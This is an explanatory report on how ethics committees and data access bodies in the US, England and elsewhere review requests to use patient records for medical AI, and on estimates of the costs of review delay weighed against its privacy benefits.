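# Research speed and ethics review for medical AI built on patient records

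## How patient records reach a medical AI project and who checks the request

Medical AI systems learn from records that doctors, nurses and laboratories made while treating people. A model that predicts which asthma patients will get worse needs the histories of thousands of past patients, and a system that detects dangerous prescriptions needs real prescriptions. This is *secondary use*, which means using health records for a purpose other than the care for which staff collected them. Researchers rarely ask each patient for permission. Instead, two kinds of committee check the request for records. An *ethics committee*, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain, must approve research on people or their data. A *data access committee* belongs to whoever holds the records, such as a hospital, a health service or a company,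 and decides which projects may use them.

The checks exist because patients can be harmed if their medical records reach the wrong hands. Removing names and other direct identifiers produces *de-identified data*, which lowers the risk, but a rare disease or an unusual run of hospital visits may still let someone work out whose record it is. This is called *re-identification*. Not using the records also has a downside, because little is known about how a medical AI system performs until it has been tried on real patients' data. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. Most of the others relied on exam questions or invented patients. Slow access to records is one plausible reason among several.

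### Deciding whether it is research on people

A project's research question largely determines how much checking its data request will need. Coded prescriptions from GP practices may be enough, but a team that also wants hospital and death records for the same patients will need further permissions. Edwards, Pickett and colleagues (2023), in *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, found nine large national databases of British GP records open to outside researchers, with different costs, timescales and access procedures. The choice of database therefore also determines who checks the request.

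Someone then has to decide whether the project counts as research on people. In the US, the test comes from the Common Rule, the research ethics regulation that federal agencies share. The version in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers research that those agencies conduct, support or regulate. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either gathers information by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could "readily" find out.

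Under the regulation, a team can train a model on tens of millions of de-identified records without having any human subjects, so no IRB needs to review the project. The regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. In August 2025, the University of Washington independently reinterpreted "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data at its medical school now needs IRB review, reasoning that AI systems may re-identify people in datasets that once seemed safe.

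The regulation does not specify who must make this first decision. Universities usually leave it to IRB office staff, who often work from a worksheet that the researcher fills in.

### Care, quality improvement and operations

A lot of work on patient records never reaches an ethics committee because it does not count as research. The Common Rule defines research by its purpose, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that trains a model on its own records to predict which patients will come back within a month, so that it can plan its beds, is carrying out hospital operations. If another team uses the same records and code to find out whether such models work in hospitals generally, it is doing research and may need IRB review, even though the same number of people have looked at the records.

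A project labelled quality improvement can still legally be research. HHS states that any activity meeting the definition of research counts as research, whatever programme it belongs to, and that service programmes may include such activities. But someone inside the hospital has to notice that a project meets the definition, and the people running it usually choose the label.

England makes a similar distinction. Direct care (treating the individual patient), local audits and service evaluations don't need REC review. A hospital would check its own infection rates less often if it had to convene a committee first. But a patient's privacy depends on what the records contain and who sees them, not on the purpose of the work. AI makes the distinction even harder to justify, since a model built to solve one hospital's problem can later go to other hospitals or to a company.

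### What an ethics committee may refuse

If the project is research on people and no exemption applies, it goes to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse, and it must explain a refusal in writing. A single experienced member can review some minimal-risk studies and approve them or ask for changes, but only the full committee can refuse them.

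The institutional review board (IRB) must find that the study keeps risks to patients low and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge the study may yield. It must also find that patients are selected fairly and that their privacy is adequately protected. Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. For an AI project, an IRB can therefore ask whether a training dataset might leak, but on a plain reading its job does not include asking whether the finished model will lead insurers to treat some group of patients worse.

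Two reform ideas concern this step. In *single review*, one ethics committee decides for every site in a study, and in *risk-tiered review*, the depth of review depends on the study's risk.

### Exemptions, consent waivers and de-identification in the US

An *exemption* frees a low-risk study from full ethics review. The Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable records if any one of four conditions holds: (1) the records are public; (2) the researcher records the information in a form that does not readily reveal identities, and neither contacts nor re-identifies anyone; (3) HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, already regulates the use as research, health care operations or public health; or (4) a federal agency is reusing government records under federal privacy statutes. The HIPAA condition can cover hospital researchers reading fully identifiable notes, but HIPAA still normally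 requires the patient's authorization or a waiver from an IRB or a similar privacy board.

Where no exemption fits, the default is consent from each patient. A *consent waiver* is permission to use identifiable records without asking, and an IRB may grant one only if it finds that:

- the research carries no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination;
- the team could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
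- the team could not practicably do it with records in a non-identifiable form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect patients' rights and welfare;
- patients will receive relevant information afterwards, where that is appropriate.

An AI team that wants a million records can easily argue that it cannot write to a million people for consent, but it will have more trouble explaining why it needs their identities. The IRB can never waive consent for the records of a patient who refused a hospital's request for broad consent to future research.

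De-identifying the records avoids most of these requirements. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to do it. Under *safe harbor*, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the state level, and every part of a date except the year. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and documents the analysis.

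Once the data holder has de-identified the records by either route, the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with the data. HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), there is no fixed threshold for a "very small" risk, so the expert decides what that means for each dataset. The Network adds that the regulations put no time limit on the expert's certificate, though some experts set one because risks change.

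### The English rules

In England, a research team that wants confidential patient information needs a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee (REC). Because doctors owe their patients a duty of confidentiality, the team also needs either the patients' consent or "section 251 support", named after a section of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on whether the public interest is strong enough to lift the duty temporarily. For research, the Health Research Authority makes the decision, as its *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?* explains.

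Reviewers can ask about mundane details. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025) record that members asked the applicants for one research resource how they would pay for it and how often data would flow between organisations, which was once a year. Members also wanted the notices to patients to give the project's own opt-out more prominence than the national one. The group supported the application, with conditions.

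The national opt-out records a patient's choice not to have their confidential information used for research or planning. It does not affect the patient's own care. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* says the opt-out was introduced on 25 May 2018 and gives health and adult social care organisations until 31 July 2022 to comply. Under NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document*, the opt-out applies to any project that relies on section 251 support, unless the project has a specific exemption. It generally does not apply to data that count as anonymised, so a research dataset may still include anonymised data about patients who have opted out.

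### Access, contract, secure environment, release

Ethics committee approval does not give researchers a right to the data. In the US, an institution's officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, although they cannot approve one that it has rejected. In the UK, the GP practice is the legal controller of its GP records and can decide whether researchers may use them. According to Edwards and colleagues, researchers usually next submit a proposal to an oversight committee at the data holder. The European Union is building its own permit system for this stage, the European Health Data Space.

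Unlike ethics committees, data access committees ask whether the team has the skills and security training, whether the data could answer the research question, and whether less sensitive data would do. UKHSA's *Approval standards and guidelines* requires applicants relying on section 251 to show that they have discussed all reasonable alternatives to confidential data with the agency and ruled them out. A data access committee can refuse a request on any of these grounds, even if the study is ethical.

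A contract usually follows, and either side can delay it. It sets out who may use the data, for what purpose and until when. In England the contract can affect the data's legal status. NHS Digital treated pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the name, as meeting the privacy regulator's code of practice when a framework contract and a data sharing agreement were in place. American law requires less. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a hospital must require a data use agreement when it shares a "limited data set", which keeps some identifying detail, but not when it shares de-identified data.

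The researchers then either receive a copy of the data or work inside a *secure data environment* (also called a trusted research environment), a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records without taking them away. The operator decides which software they may bring in and the smallest group of patients they may report on. *Output checking*, which means inspecting what researchers want to take out, is meant to stop patient-level data from leaving.

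A trained model is harder to inspect than a table of averages because it may have memorised parts of the records it learned from. In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026) advises applicants to say whether they will keep, reuse or share the model. Huang is a reviewer for Emory University's IRB, but the slides are not official policy. Huang would usually consult an AI expert when a team plans to distribute a model that was trained on identifiable records and may disclose them. If a patient withdraws, the team can delete the patient's notes from its files, but the model has already learned from them. Huang warns teams not to promise retraining unless they can do it.

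### Two projects

The study by Normand and colleagues tested whether a language model could review patients' medicines for safety. It used the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The team, led from a unit of the UK's science department, filled in an access request and a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks. The local Data Access and Asset Group then approved the study. The records were pseudonymised, and the local arrangements did not require each patient's consent. The organisations controlling the data heard about the project and could withdraw their patients from it. The team names no research ethics committee in its appendix on governance and ethical approval.

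The team had access to the records from 8 June to 8 November 2025. The records stayed inside a trusted research environment, so the team ran the models there on two graphics processors. An experienced clinician reviewed 277 patients. The system caught every case in which something was wrong but got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients, a gap that exam questions would probably not have exposed.

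*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes the American project. The team, mostly staff of the drug company Sanofi, trained a model on about half of a de-identified dataset of some 75 million patients from TriNetX, a company that gathers hospital records. They describe the study as "exempt from informed consent" because it reuses existing data, involves no contact with patients and meets the HIPAA standard by expert determination. They name no IRB in that statement. Expert determination suits this study because the model uses the number of days between each event and the patient's first, and safe harbor would have reduced the dates to years.

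The expert's determination dates from a "refresh" in December 2020, more than five years before the paper. This is allowed because the regulations set no expiry date. But the determination is less reassuring if the data, or the means of identifying people in them, have changed since then.

Nobody asked the patients in either project, but the checks differed. In Cheshire and Merseyside, a committee reviewed the specific study, and the data controllers could withdraw. The safeguard that Du and colleagues report applies to the dataset, so it would be the same whether the next user wanted to predict asthma attacks or price insurance. Similar work on the University of Washington's own medical data might now need IRB review.

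### Three different delays

When researchers complain of "ethics delay", they may mean the time taken by any of three steps. In *ethics review*, an ethics committee decides whether the study is acceptable. In *data access approval*, the data holder decides whether this team may have these data, a step that includes training, security checks and the contract. *Data preparation* is extracting, linking and cleaning the records so that they can be analysed.

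Edwards and colleagues warn that the "access times" data holders quote often cover only the time up to the committee's approval and leave out the wait for linkage and extraction that follows.

Neither project's account mentions an ethics committee, but both projects had practical problems that a faster ethics review would not have solved. Normand and colleagues needed "substantial" processing to turn linked tables into patient histories, and the clinician's review began only in October, about four months into a five-month window. Data preparation does not account for all of that time, since the main model they tested came out only in August. Du and colleagues had a dataset that a company had already assembled, but they still left a rival model from Stanford out of their asthma tests because it used a different system of diagnosis codes and translating between the two would have taken too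 much work.

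## Estimates of what delay costs and what review is worth

A slow ethics review does no harm if the data would not have been ready any sooner, but it may lead to deaths if it postpones a finding that doctors would have acted on. Some critics have tried to estimate the number of deaths. Simon Whitney, an ethicist at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, and Carl Schneider, of the University of Michigan, published the best-known method in 2011.

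### How critics count the lives

Whitney and Schneider's example is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial in which doctors in 16 countries gave heart attack patients aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. To enrol a patient, British doctors only had to mention that the treatment was part of some research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 177 patients a month, and the much larger United States enrolled 12. They calculated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if the US had enrolled as many patients a month as Britain.

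They then multiplied four numbers:

*lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment*

*Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) gives the calculation as 19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75%, or 6,538 lives. (The rounded inputs multiply to about 6,600. A fall of 5.55% gives the published total.) The 19,633 comes from 760,000 American hospital admissions for heart attacks in 1987, about 31% of which were suitable for the drug. The 75% reflects a rise in the drug's use from under 1% before the trial to 76% of suitable patients in 1998.

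The length of the delay is the least certain input. Whitney and Schneider give a more cautious estimate of six months, but they also calculate that the trial would have finished 20 months sooner if American doctors had enrolled patients at the same rate per head of population as British doctors. Putting 20 months into the formula gives more than 16,000 deaths. They acknowledge that they cannot prove how much of the delay the consent rules caused, and that few trials find such a large benefit for such a common disease.

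In an older, cruder estimate, Christie and colleagues concluded that delay kills about 60 patients a year in Australia. About 360 more Australians survive cancer each year than the year before, and ethics review of one cancer trial took two months, so they took a sixth of 360. This assumes that research produced the whole improvement in survival and that every study behind it waited two months.

Whitney expanded the argument into a book, *From Oversight to Overkill*, in 2023. *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs*, a favourable review in the free-market think tank magazine City Journal, reports that estimates of the deaths from the ISIS-2 delay range from 3,600 to 10,000. The book adds other cases, including SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for extremely premature babies. Researchers had to get mothers' consent before the birth, which added $200,000 to the cost and delayed enrolment by two years.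 The trial found that more babies survived at the higher oxygen level.

Strahan (2023), in a review of *From Oversight to Overkill* that shares the book's title, repeats an estimate of 6,000 lives for the ISIS-2 trial but slightly misdescribes the trial as "paused for over a year". Slow American recruitment delayed it.

More recently, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argued in *Science Is the Thing* that the costs of American ethics review to science "far outweigh" the protection it gives. They rely on cases, several from their own careers. In one, Morris asked to be a subject in a brain-scan study Morris had designed, so that students could watch. The approval arrived after the semester had ended, so the students missed the scan, but the study still went ahead and led to a publication. Such cases show that review can be exasperating, but not how often it delays important research.

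None of these cases involves a project that only reads existing records. This difference matters most for ISIS-2, where the delay came from asking patients for consent at the bedside. An AI team with a consent waiver or de-identified data doesn't ask patients for consent. It may still wait for a committee, but the eight months in Whitney and Schneider's calculation are not an estimate of that wait.

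### Objections to the estimate

Hunter's article in the *Medical Journal of Australia* replies directly to Whitney and Schneider. One of Hunter's objections is that they blame bureaucracy for delay caused by ethical requirements. Researchers should get informed consent whether or not a committee makes them, so the time it takes should not be attributed to regulation. Hunter accepts that the American rules may have been too strict. Some of the eight months came from asking for proper consent at all, and some from the length of the form, but nobody has separated the two.

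Hunter shows how alarming the argument looks when applied to committees by scaling the figure to 77 days, the average review time in New South Wales in 2012, which gives 2,087 deaths. But this combines American patients with Australian review times, so it doesn't describe either country.

Hunter also points out that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so a delay to one study hardly changes the total amount of research. This is a good argument when a team has another study of similar value ready to start, because the only loss is then the difference in value between the two. The argument is weaker when the delayed study is much more important than whatever the team does instead, as ISIS-2 probably was. It is also weaker when a team has funding for only one project, although Hunter says that such a team can usually find useful preparation to do.

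The delay also depends on whether other work on the project can continue during the review. Whitney and Schneider say that researchers used to apply for approval while they were still working out the details, so they lost little time. Committees now expect a finished plan, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements. For an AI project, the delay depends largely on when the data holder starts preparing the records. In the British databases that Edwards and colleagues surveyed, records are linked and extracted after the data holder approves the project. If that approval has to wait for the ethics committee, every day of ethics review postpones the result.

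Another problem is that Whitney and Schneider chose a trial that they already knew had succeeded, whereas a committee has to act before anyone knows the result. Hunter writes that delay causes no deaths in the many trials with negative results. That is slightly overstated, because doctors can stop using a common treatment if a trial shows that it does not work. Similarly, a disappointing result like Normand and colleagues' might persuade a hospital not to rely on an AI system. But most studies change nothing by themselves, so an estimate based on a famous success will be far too high for a typical project.

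Finally, the estimate leaves out any improvement that a committee makes to a study. Hunter admits that the evidence for such improvements is weak. Decision letters suggest that committees mostly prevent minor harms, and even that is a benefit only if the committee was right. In Hunter's example, an international study met more resistance from the ethics committee in New Zealand than from committees elsewhere. The researchers thought the committee was overzealous, but it may have been the only one to notice a real risk.

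The two sides partly agree. Whitney and Schneider say that a complete analysis should also count the lives that regulation saves. Hunter says that delays that don't improve decisions should be eliminated, and gives review by multiple committees as an example. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, also said that review by many local committees was likely to be burdensome for studies at several sites. They found no national system in the US for collecting evidence on how review affects research.

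### The cost of delay as a formula

A version of the calculation that allows for these objections is:

*expected loss = yearly benefit if adopted × chance that the study leads to adoption × years of delay that nothing else would have caused*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model would prevent 100 deaths a year if hospitals adopted it, the study has a 10% chance of leading to adoption, and ethics review delays it by 47 days. The expected loss from the delay is 100 × 0.10 × 47/365, or about 1.3 deaths. This is an average over many such projects, of which only about one in ten would lead to adoption and so lose about 13 lives to the delay.

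The answer depends heavily on when the data holder prepares the data:

| Data preparation | Delay due to review alone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Starts after the 47-day review | 47 days | 1.3 |
| Takes 30 days, alongside the review | 17 days | 0.5 |
| Takes 60 days, alongside the review | None | 0 |

In the last row, a faster committee would save no lives, because the team would still be waiting for its data. The review could take the same 47 days in all three cases, so its length is a poor guide to how many lives a faster review would save unless one also knows what else was happening at the time.

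Review may do more harm by making teams abandon projects than by delaying them. Suppose that hospitals would use the model for five years before something better replaced it. The project's expected benefit is then 50 lives saved (100 × 0.10 × 5), all of which is lost if review makes the team give up. A 2.6% chance of that is equivalent to the 47-day delay in expected lives lost. Whitney and Schneider mention that regulation may discourage researchers from attempting some studies, but their formula doesn't include this loss.

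The same reasoning can also support review. If a committee persuaded the team to test its model on a group of patients it had overlooked, and this raised the chance of adoption from 10% to about 10.3%, that small improvement would make up for the whole delay. Evidence is needed to establish how often committees bring about such improvements.

### The value of protection as a formula

The matching formula for the benefit of review is:

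*expected harm prevented = people affected × reduction in the chance of harm × severity*

The benefit of review is harder to estimate than the harm of delay because the necessary data are much harder to find. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, tried to estimate the chance of harm using an American government list of breaches that each affected at least 500 patients. They calculated that breaches at healthcare providers exposed about 68,700 records a year, equivalent to 0.02% of the population. About 0.7% of Americans are injured on the roads each year. They call their breach estimate very rough and say that the true risk is unknown.

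The formula needs an estimate of how much review reduces breaches, which depends on how often research projects would leak records without it. Even an exact breach rate would not provide this, because most of the breaches on the list happened at hospitals, clinics and their contractors, and would have happened whether or not anyone used the records for research. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, adds that an average probability does not show who bears the risk or how bad the harm would be. A breach rate counts a leaked record of a broken wrist the same as a leaked record of psychiatric treatment.

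Averages are also unreliable when a few events cause most of the damage. Three breaches at data management and record-system companies accounted for 6.4 million of the 6.9 million records in Porsdam Mann and colleagues' total. The same estimate for a period without those breaches would have been about 13 times lower. A committee could do useful work for decades without preventing a large breach, and preventing just one could justify its existence.

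This would be very hard to detect from experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that review halves the chance of a project leaking its records, from 0.2% to 0.1%. If each project held the records of a million patients, review would spare an average of 1,000 patients per project from exposure. But a researcher would need to compare roughly 23,000 reviewed projects with 23,000 unreviewed ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

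Lost trust is harder still to measure, because it can affect people whose records were never in the project. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, cites surveys in which 12% to 15% of patients said they had withheld information from health workers because of privacy concerns. The surveys covered health records in general, so they do not show how much of this concern is due to research. But a patient who hides a drug problem from a doctor may get the wrong treatment, and the gap in the record can make AI models trained on it less accurate. Other patients withdraw their data. Ben Goldacre, who wrote a government-commissioned report on health data, blamed "missteps" for three million opt-outs in England, Healthcare Leader reported. If one scandal can prompt opt-outs on this scale, the number of people affected may be much larger than the number of patients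 in the dataset.

Ploug also describes harms that can occur without a breach. A study using registry data found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 a year more than average. Such a finding could add to the stigma of obesity even if nobody identifies a patient. However, American ethics review does little to prevent this kind of harm, since IRBs are not supposed to consider such long-range effects.

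Days of delay are easier to count than breaches that never happened, so comparing the two totals tends to make review look worse than it is. Critics of review have a similar problem, because a patient who dies because nobody did a study does not appear in any list of incidents. In *The other side of the coin*, Jones, Laurie and colleagues (2017) studied the harm that comes from leaving health data unused and asked why it is so difficult to identify. *The problems that occur when health data is not used*, an article in The Conversation, suggests that non-use may be a greater risk to well-being than misuse, though one that is hard to quantify.

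### Consent, duty and profit

Some objections to using records without consent would remain even if nobody came to harm. Patients tell doctors private things to get treatment, and they have a claim to decide who else learns those things. Ploug argues that a committee cannot make this decision for them, because people weigh risks and benefits according to their own values, which the committee doesn't know. Someone might gladly help a cancer study but refuse one that calculates how much obese patients cost.

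Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that confidentiality matters, but argue that refusing consent does little to keep a record private, since the hospital stores it anyway. Refusals also affect other people. In one review that they cite, only about half of patients agreed to let researchers use their records, and the two groups differed in age, income, health and other respects. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70% and research using the registry stopped. Ploug answers that such differences don't always distort results and that statisticians can partly correct for them. Missing patients may still be a serious problem for medical AI. Müller points out that a model may fail to recognise skin cancer on a skin tone that was rare in its training data.

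Health systems can also respect patients without asking each of them for permission. The bioethicists Kass and Faden, whom *Genomic testing in healthcare* quotes, think research ethics has relied too heavily on consent. They want health systems to involve patients in decisions about research, keep them informed, and put the findings into practice. This is the most persuasive reply to patients' claim to control their records, but it doesn't help a patient who learns about a study and objects to it. An opt-out lets that patient refuse, and it loses fewer records than requiring everyone to sign a form, because people who never respond stay in the dataset.

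A second argument is that patients have a duty to contribute, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues base on the "duty of easy rescue". Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a life. They extend this duty to groups, so if everyone could end a blood shortage by giving a few millilitres, everyone ought to give them. Sharing records for low-risk research likewise burdens each patient very little and could benefit many people, so they think ethics committees should normally allow it without consent. According to *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?*, Faden and colleagues (2013) also hold that patients have an obligation to help improve the healthcare system that treats them.

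Ploug and Müller both reject the comparison between sharing a record and pulling someone out of a pond. At best, sharing a record helps someone develop a tool that someone else may use years later to save a third person. Ploug concludes that people have only an "imperfect" duty to help others, which leaves them free to choose how, for example by giving blood or money. But sharing a record takes no time or money, so people can do it and still give blood, which weakens Ploug's reply.

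The comparison with tax is harder to dismiss, because taxes also help strangers indirectly and governments collect them without asking for consent. Ploug responds more convincingly here, arguing that a medical record, unlike money, reveals something about a particular person and serves a more specific purpose. People may therefore have good reason to want a say over their records that they don't have over their taxes. The duty to contribute is most convincing when the records reveal little about anyone and the benefits are likely to reach the public.

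The benefits may instead go mainly to a company, as they might in Sanofi's TriNetX project. The Conversation's *The public needs to know why health data are used without consent* distinguishes between a hospital using its own data to improve its services and an organisation supplying data to others for money. Patients may feel differently about the second, particularly if they later have to pay for the product. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, reviewed 25 publications and found warnings that companies may put profit before fair patient care. They also found that it remains unresolved whether people who contribute data should be paid or share in the benefits.

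Supporters of data sharing sometimes argue that patients have no exclusive right to their records, because taxes and insurance contributions paid for the care that produced them. Müller disputes this, arguing that the records are still personal. Even if the supporters are right, their argument doesn't justify giving companies the data cheaply, because a public that paid for the records has a claim to some of what companies earn from them.

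A company's profit, however, takes nothing away from the patients whose records it used, and some useful products would not exist without that profit. Keeping companies out could deprive patients of the product without getting them any money. Ploug's concern about price still matters, since a company with a monopoly can earn more by selling a drug at a high price to a few people than at a low price to many. But a consent form would not lower the price. A health service has more chance of doing so when it negotiates the data contract, where it can ask for a fee, a share of the revenue or a lower price for its own patients.

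## Measured time and money spent on approval

Whitney and Schneider had to infer the delay to ISIS-2 from enrolment rates. Many ethics committees now publish how long their reviews take, and some research teams have described how long they waited for records. These figures are hard to compare because each organisation decides when to start and stop counting, and whether to include the time a researcher spends answering the committee's questions.

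### How long ethics committees take

At the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, new studies that went to the full committee took a median of 71 days in the first three months of 2025, according to the school's *IRB Quarter 1 (Q1) Dashboard* (2025). Those that qualified for expedited review, in which one experienced member can decide, took a median of 47 days. Both figures run from the day the researcher submits the application to the day the IRB sends its final letter, so they include the time researchers spend on revisions. The averages were higher, at 94 and 59 days, because some studies took far longer.

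The gap between the two routes is not very reliable. It reversed slightly in the previous quarter, when the median was 63 days for expedited review and 61 for full review. The dashboard also doesn't separate studies that only read records from studies that treat patients.

Hunter's average of 77 days for New South Wales dates from 2012, when 18 committees in the state's public health system reviewed 646 applications. According to the NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *Health and Medical Research Governance Project* (2013), applications that needed full review spent 45 of those days with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Some committees reported long reviews but no time with researchers, probably because staff forgot to stop the clock while researchers had the application. If so, the committees' true share was less than 45 days. Low-risk studies took 32 days on average.

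The state's later figures are lower. The office's *NSW PHOs Q3 Q4 2021 Metrics Activity Report* (2023) gives an average of 75 days for 304 studies in the third quarter of 2021, and its *Metrics Activity Report for NSW PHOs* (2025) gives 54 days for 188 studies in early 2025. Reviews may have become faster, but the office warns that it is still correcting its data and that figures may change between reports. The 2025 figure counts from the submission deadline for the committee's meeting, so it excludes any days that an early applicant spends waiting for the deadline. It also excludes the time needed to get separate permission from each hospital, which took a different office 43 days on average.

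British committees appear to be much faster. In 2025 they took a median of 28 days to review non-commercial studies and 29 days for commercial ones, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026), which covers 3,990 studies of all kinds. However, the count starts only when the application is valid, with every document in place. In trials of medicines, it also stopped while the committee waited for the applicant to answer questions. Applicants had unlimited time to reply, and the Authority acknowledges in *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026) that the published figures did not show this time. New regulations ended these pauses on 28 April 2026.

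For other research, including studies of records, the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* (2026) gives the committee 30 days for its initial review, the applicant 60 days to answer questions, and the committee another 10 days to decide. A review could therefore take 100 days even if the committee met every deadline.

Research in the NHS in England and Wales also needs legal and governance checks. Ethics review and these checks together took a median of 70 days for non-commercial studies in 2025 and 73 for commercial ones, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA and HCRW Approval* (2026). The Authority can't approve a study until applicants have answered its questions and other regulators have finished, so 70 days is probably closer than 28 to a researcher's actual wait. The 70-day figure is still uncertain, because the Authority's *Performance report*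 (2026) gives a median of 60 days for the year to March 2026, with 59% of decisions made within 60 days. The two medians are hard to reconcile, and the Authority is presumably counting in two different ways.

The Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews applications to use confidential records without consent, so its figures are the British ones most relevant to medical AI. In 2025, its full reviews of research applications took a median of 31 days, and its reviews of research projects similar to ones it had already supported took a median of 23, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). The group gave only 130 final outcomes that year, some for non-research projects. Applicants also need an ethics committee's approval, so their total wait depends on how much the two reviews overlap.

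Measured approval time can vary greatly depending on which decision is treated as the endpoint. The University of Auckland's *Auckland Health Research Ethics Committee (AHREC) Service level report* (2026) gives a median of 49 days from submission to the committee's first decision in 2025, but 73 days to final approval. In 77% of the studies that gained final approval, the first decision had been conditional, so the researchers still had changes to make.

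Researchers can take longer to answer an ethics committee's comments than the committee takes to review the study. At a hospital committee in Maputo, Mozambique, 222 applications took an average of 56 days to be approved, according to *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*. Investigators took an average of 36 days to answer the committee's comments, and the committee then took three days to approve the study.

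If a committee only wanted different wording on a form, review caused the delay even while the application was with the researcher. Review added little time if the committee found a flaw that the team would have had to fix anyway. People who used the New South Wales system complained that many applications were poor and that committees' requirements varied for no clear reason. The published averages don't distinguish useful corrections from pointless ones.

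### How long it takes to get the records

Getting the data can take much longer than ethics review. Maher, Khashan and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland's Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System*, estimate that a team waits six to twelve months from first asking for Irish maternity records to receiving them. The team needs the support of a senior clinician at each maternity unit. For a national request, a governance group reviews the study plan and the list of variables. The team then writes a data protection impact assessment and applies to each unit's local ethics committee. Two of the four units add a local governance group that meets once a month and passes its decisions to a management committee. A data manager can then extract and anonymise the records.

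Maher and colleagues had already used these records to build models that predict heavy bleeding and severe tears during childbirth, so a medical AI team could expect a similar process. But their figure of six to twelve months is an estimate by experienced users, and they don't say how many projects it is based on. It already includes ethics review, so adding a separate figure for that would count the same time twice.

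A Portuguese project shows how the delays can build up. Fronteira, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Nonspecific Effects of the Bacillus Calmette-Guérin Vaccine in Portuguese Children*, planned to find out whether children's health had changed after Portugal stopped giving every newborn a tuberculosis vaccine. They needed no contact with patients, only existing records of about 970,000 children from seven databases. They approached the database owners in March 2022. An ethics committee gave conditional approval four months later, but three government bodies also had to authorise access, and the last of them did so in October 2023. The length of the delay depends on which event stops the clock:

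| Event | Months after the first approach |
|---|---|
| Conditional ethics approval, July 2022 | 4 |
| Last data authorisation, October 2023 | 19 |
| Expected start of the full analysis, April 2024 | 25 |

Some of this time was spent protecting the children's privacy. From July 2023 the team and the data holders reworked the list of variables, partly because data protection law ruled some of them out. For example, the team received the number of days from birth to each event instead of dates of birth. The team never gained access to the tuberculosis surveillance database and had to use substitutes from another source. It is unclear how much of the 19 months this work required and how much the application spent waiting in a queue.

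Data holders' published "access times" could miss much of this delay because they often end at the committee's approval. Edwards and colleagues list what else a team may need before it can start. Its institution may need a data security accreditation, its analysts may have to take a course, and the data holder may want to discuss whether the records can answer the question. Linking two databases for the first time also usually takes longer than reusing an existing link. An AI team that wants an unusual combination of records could therefore wait much longer than the time published on the data holder's website, while a team that wants a standard extract might not.

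Two accounts from individual teams can't establish a typical wait, and a team with a bad experience may be more likely to write about it. But an official British review reached a similar conclusion. England's chief medical officer, the national statistician and NHS England asked Cathie Sudlow, a professor who had helped to run a large research programme on national records, to review how the country uses health data. HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024) summarises her finding that scientists often wait "months or even years" for secure access. Sudlow's *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024) describes the situation as "backward slippage" and calls for a simpler system. The review supports the claim that long waits are common, but "months or even years" is too wide a range to use in a calculation.

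### What review costs in money

Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues surveyed 63 American academic medical centres in 2002 to find out what their ethics committees cost. *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* (2005) reports a median of $741,920 a year, with a range from $171,014 to $4.7 million. At 43% of the centres, committee members were unpaid. Sugarman's team counted their time anyway, because doctors who review applications have less time for patients.

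The survey also found that expedited reviews cost more per application, on average, than full reviews. Sugarman's explanation was that federal rules require the chair, or someone the chair chooses, to do expedited reviews, and that person's time is expensive. Reading applications took up only 27% of the committee staff's time, slightly less than general administration.

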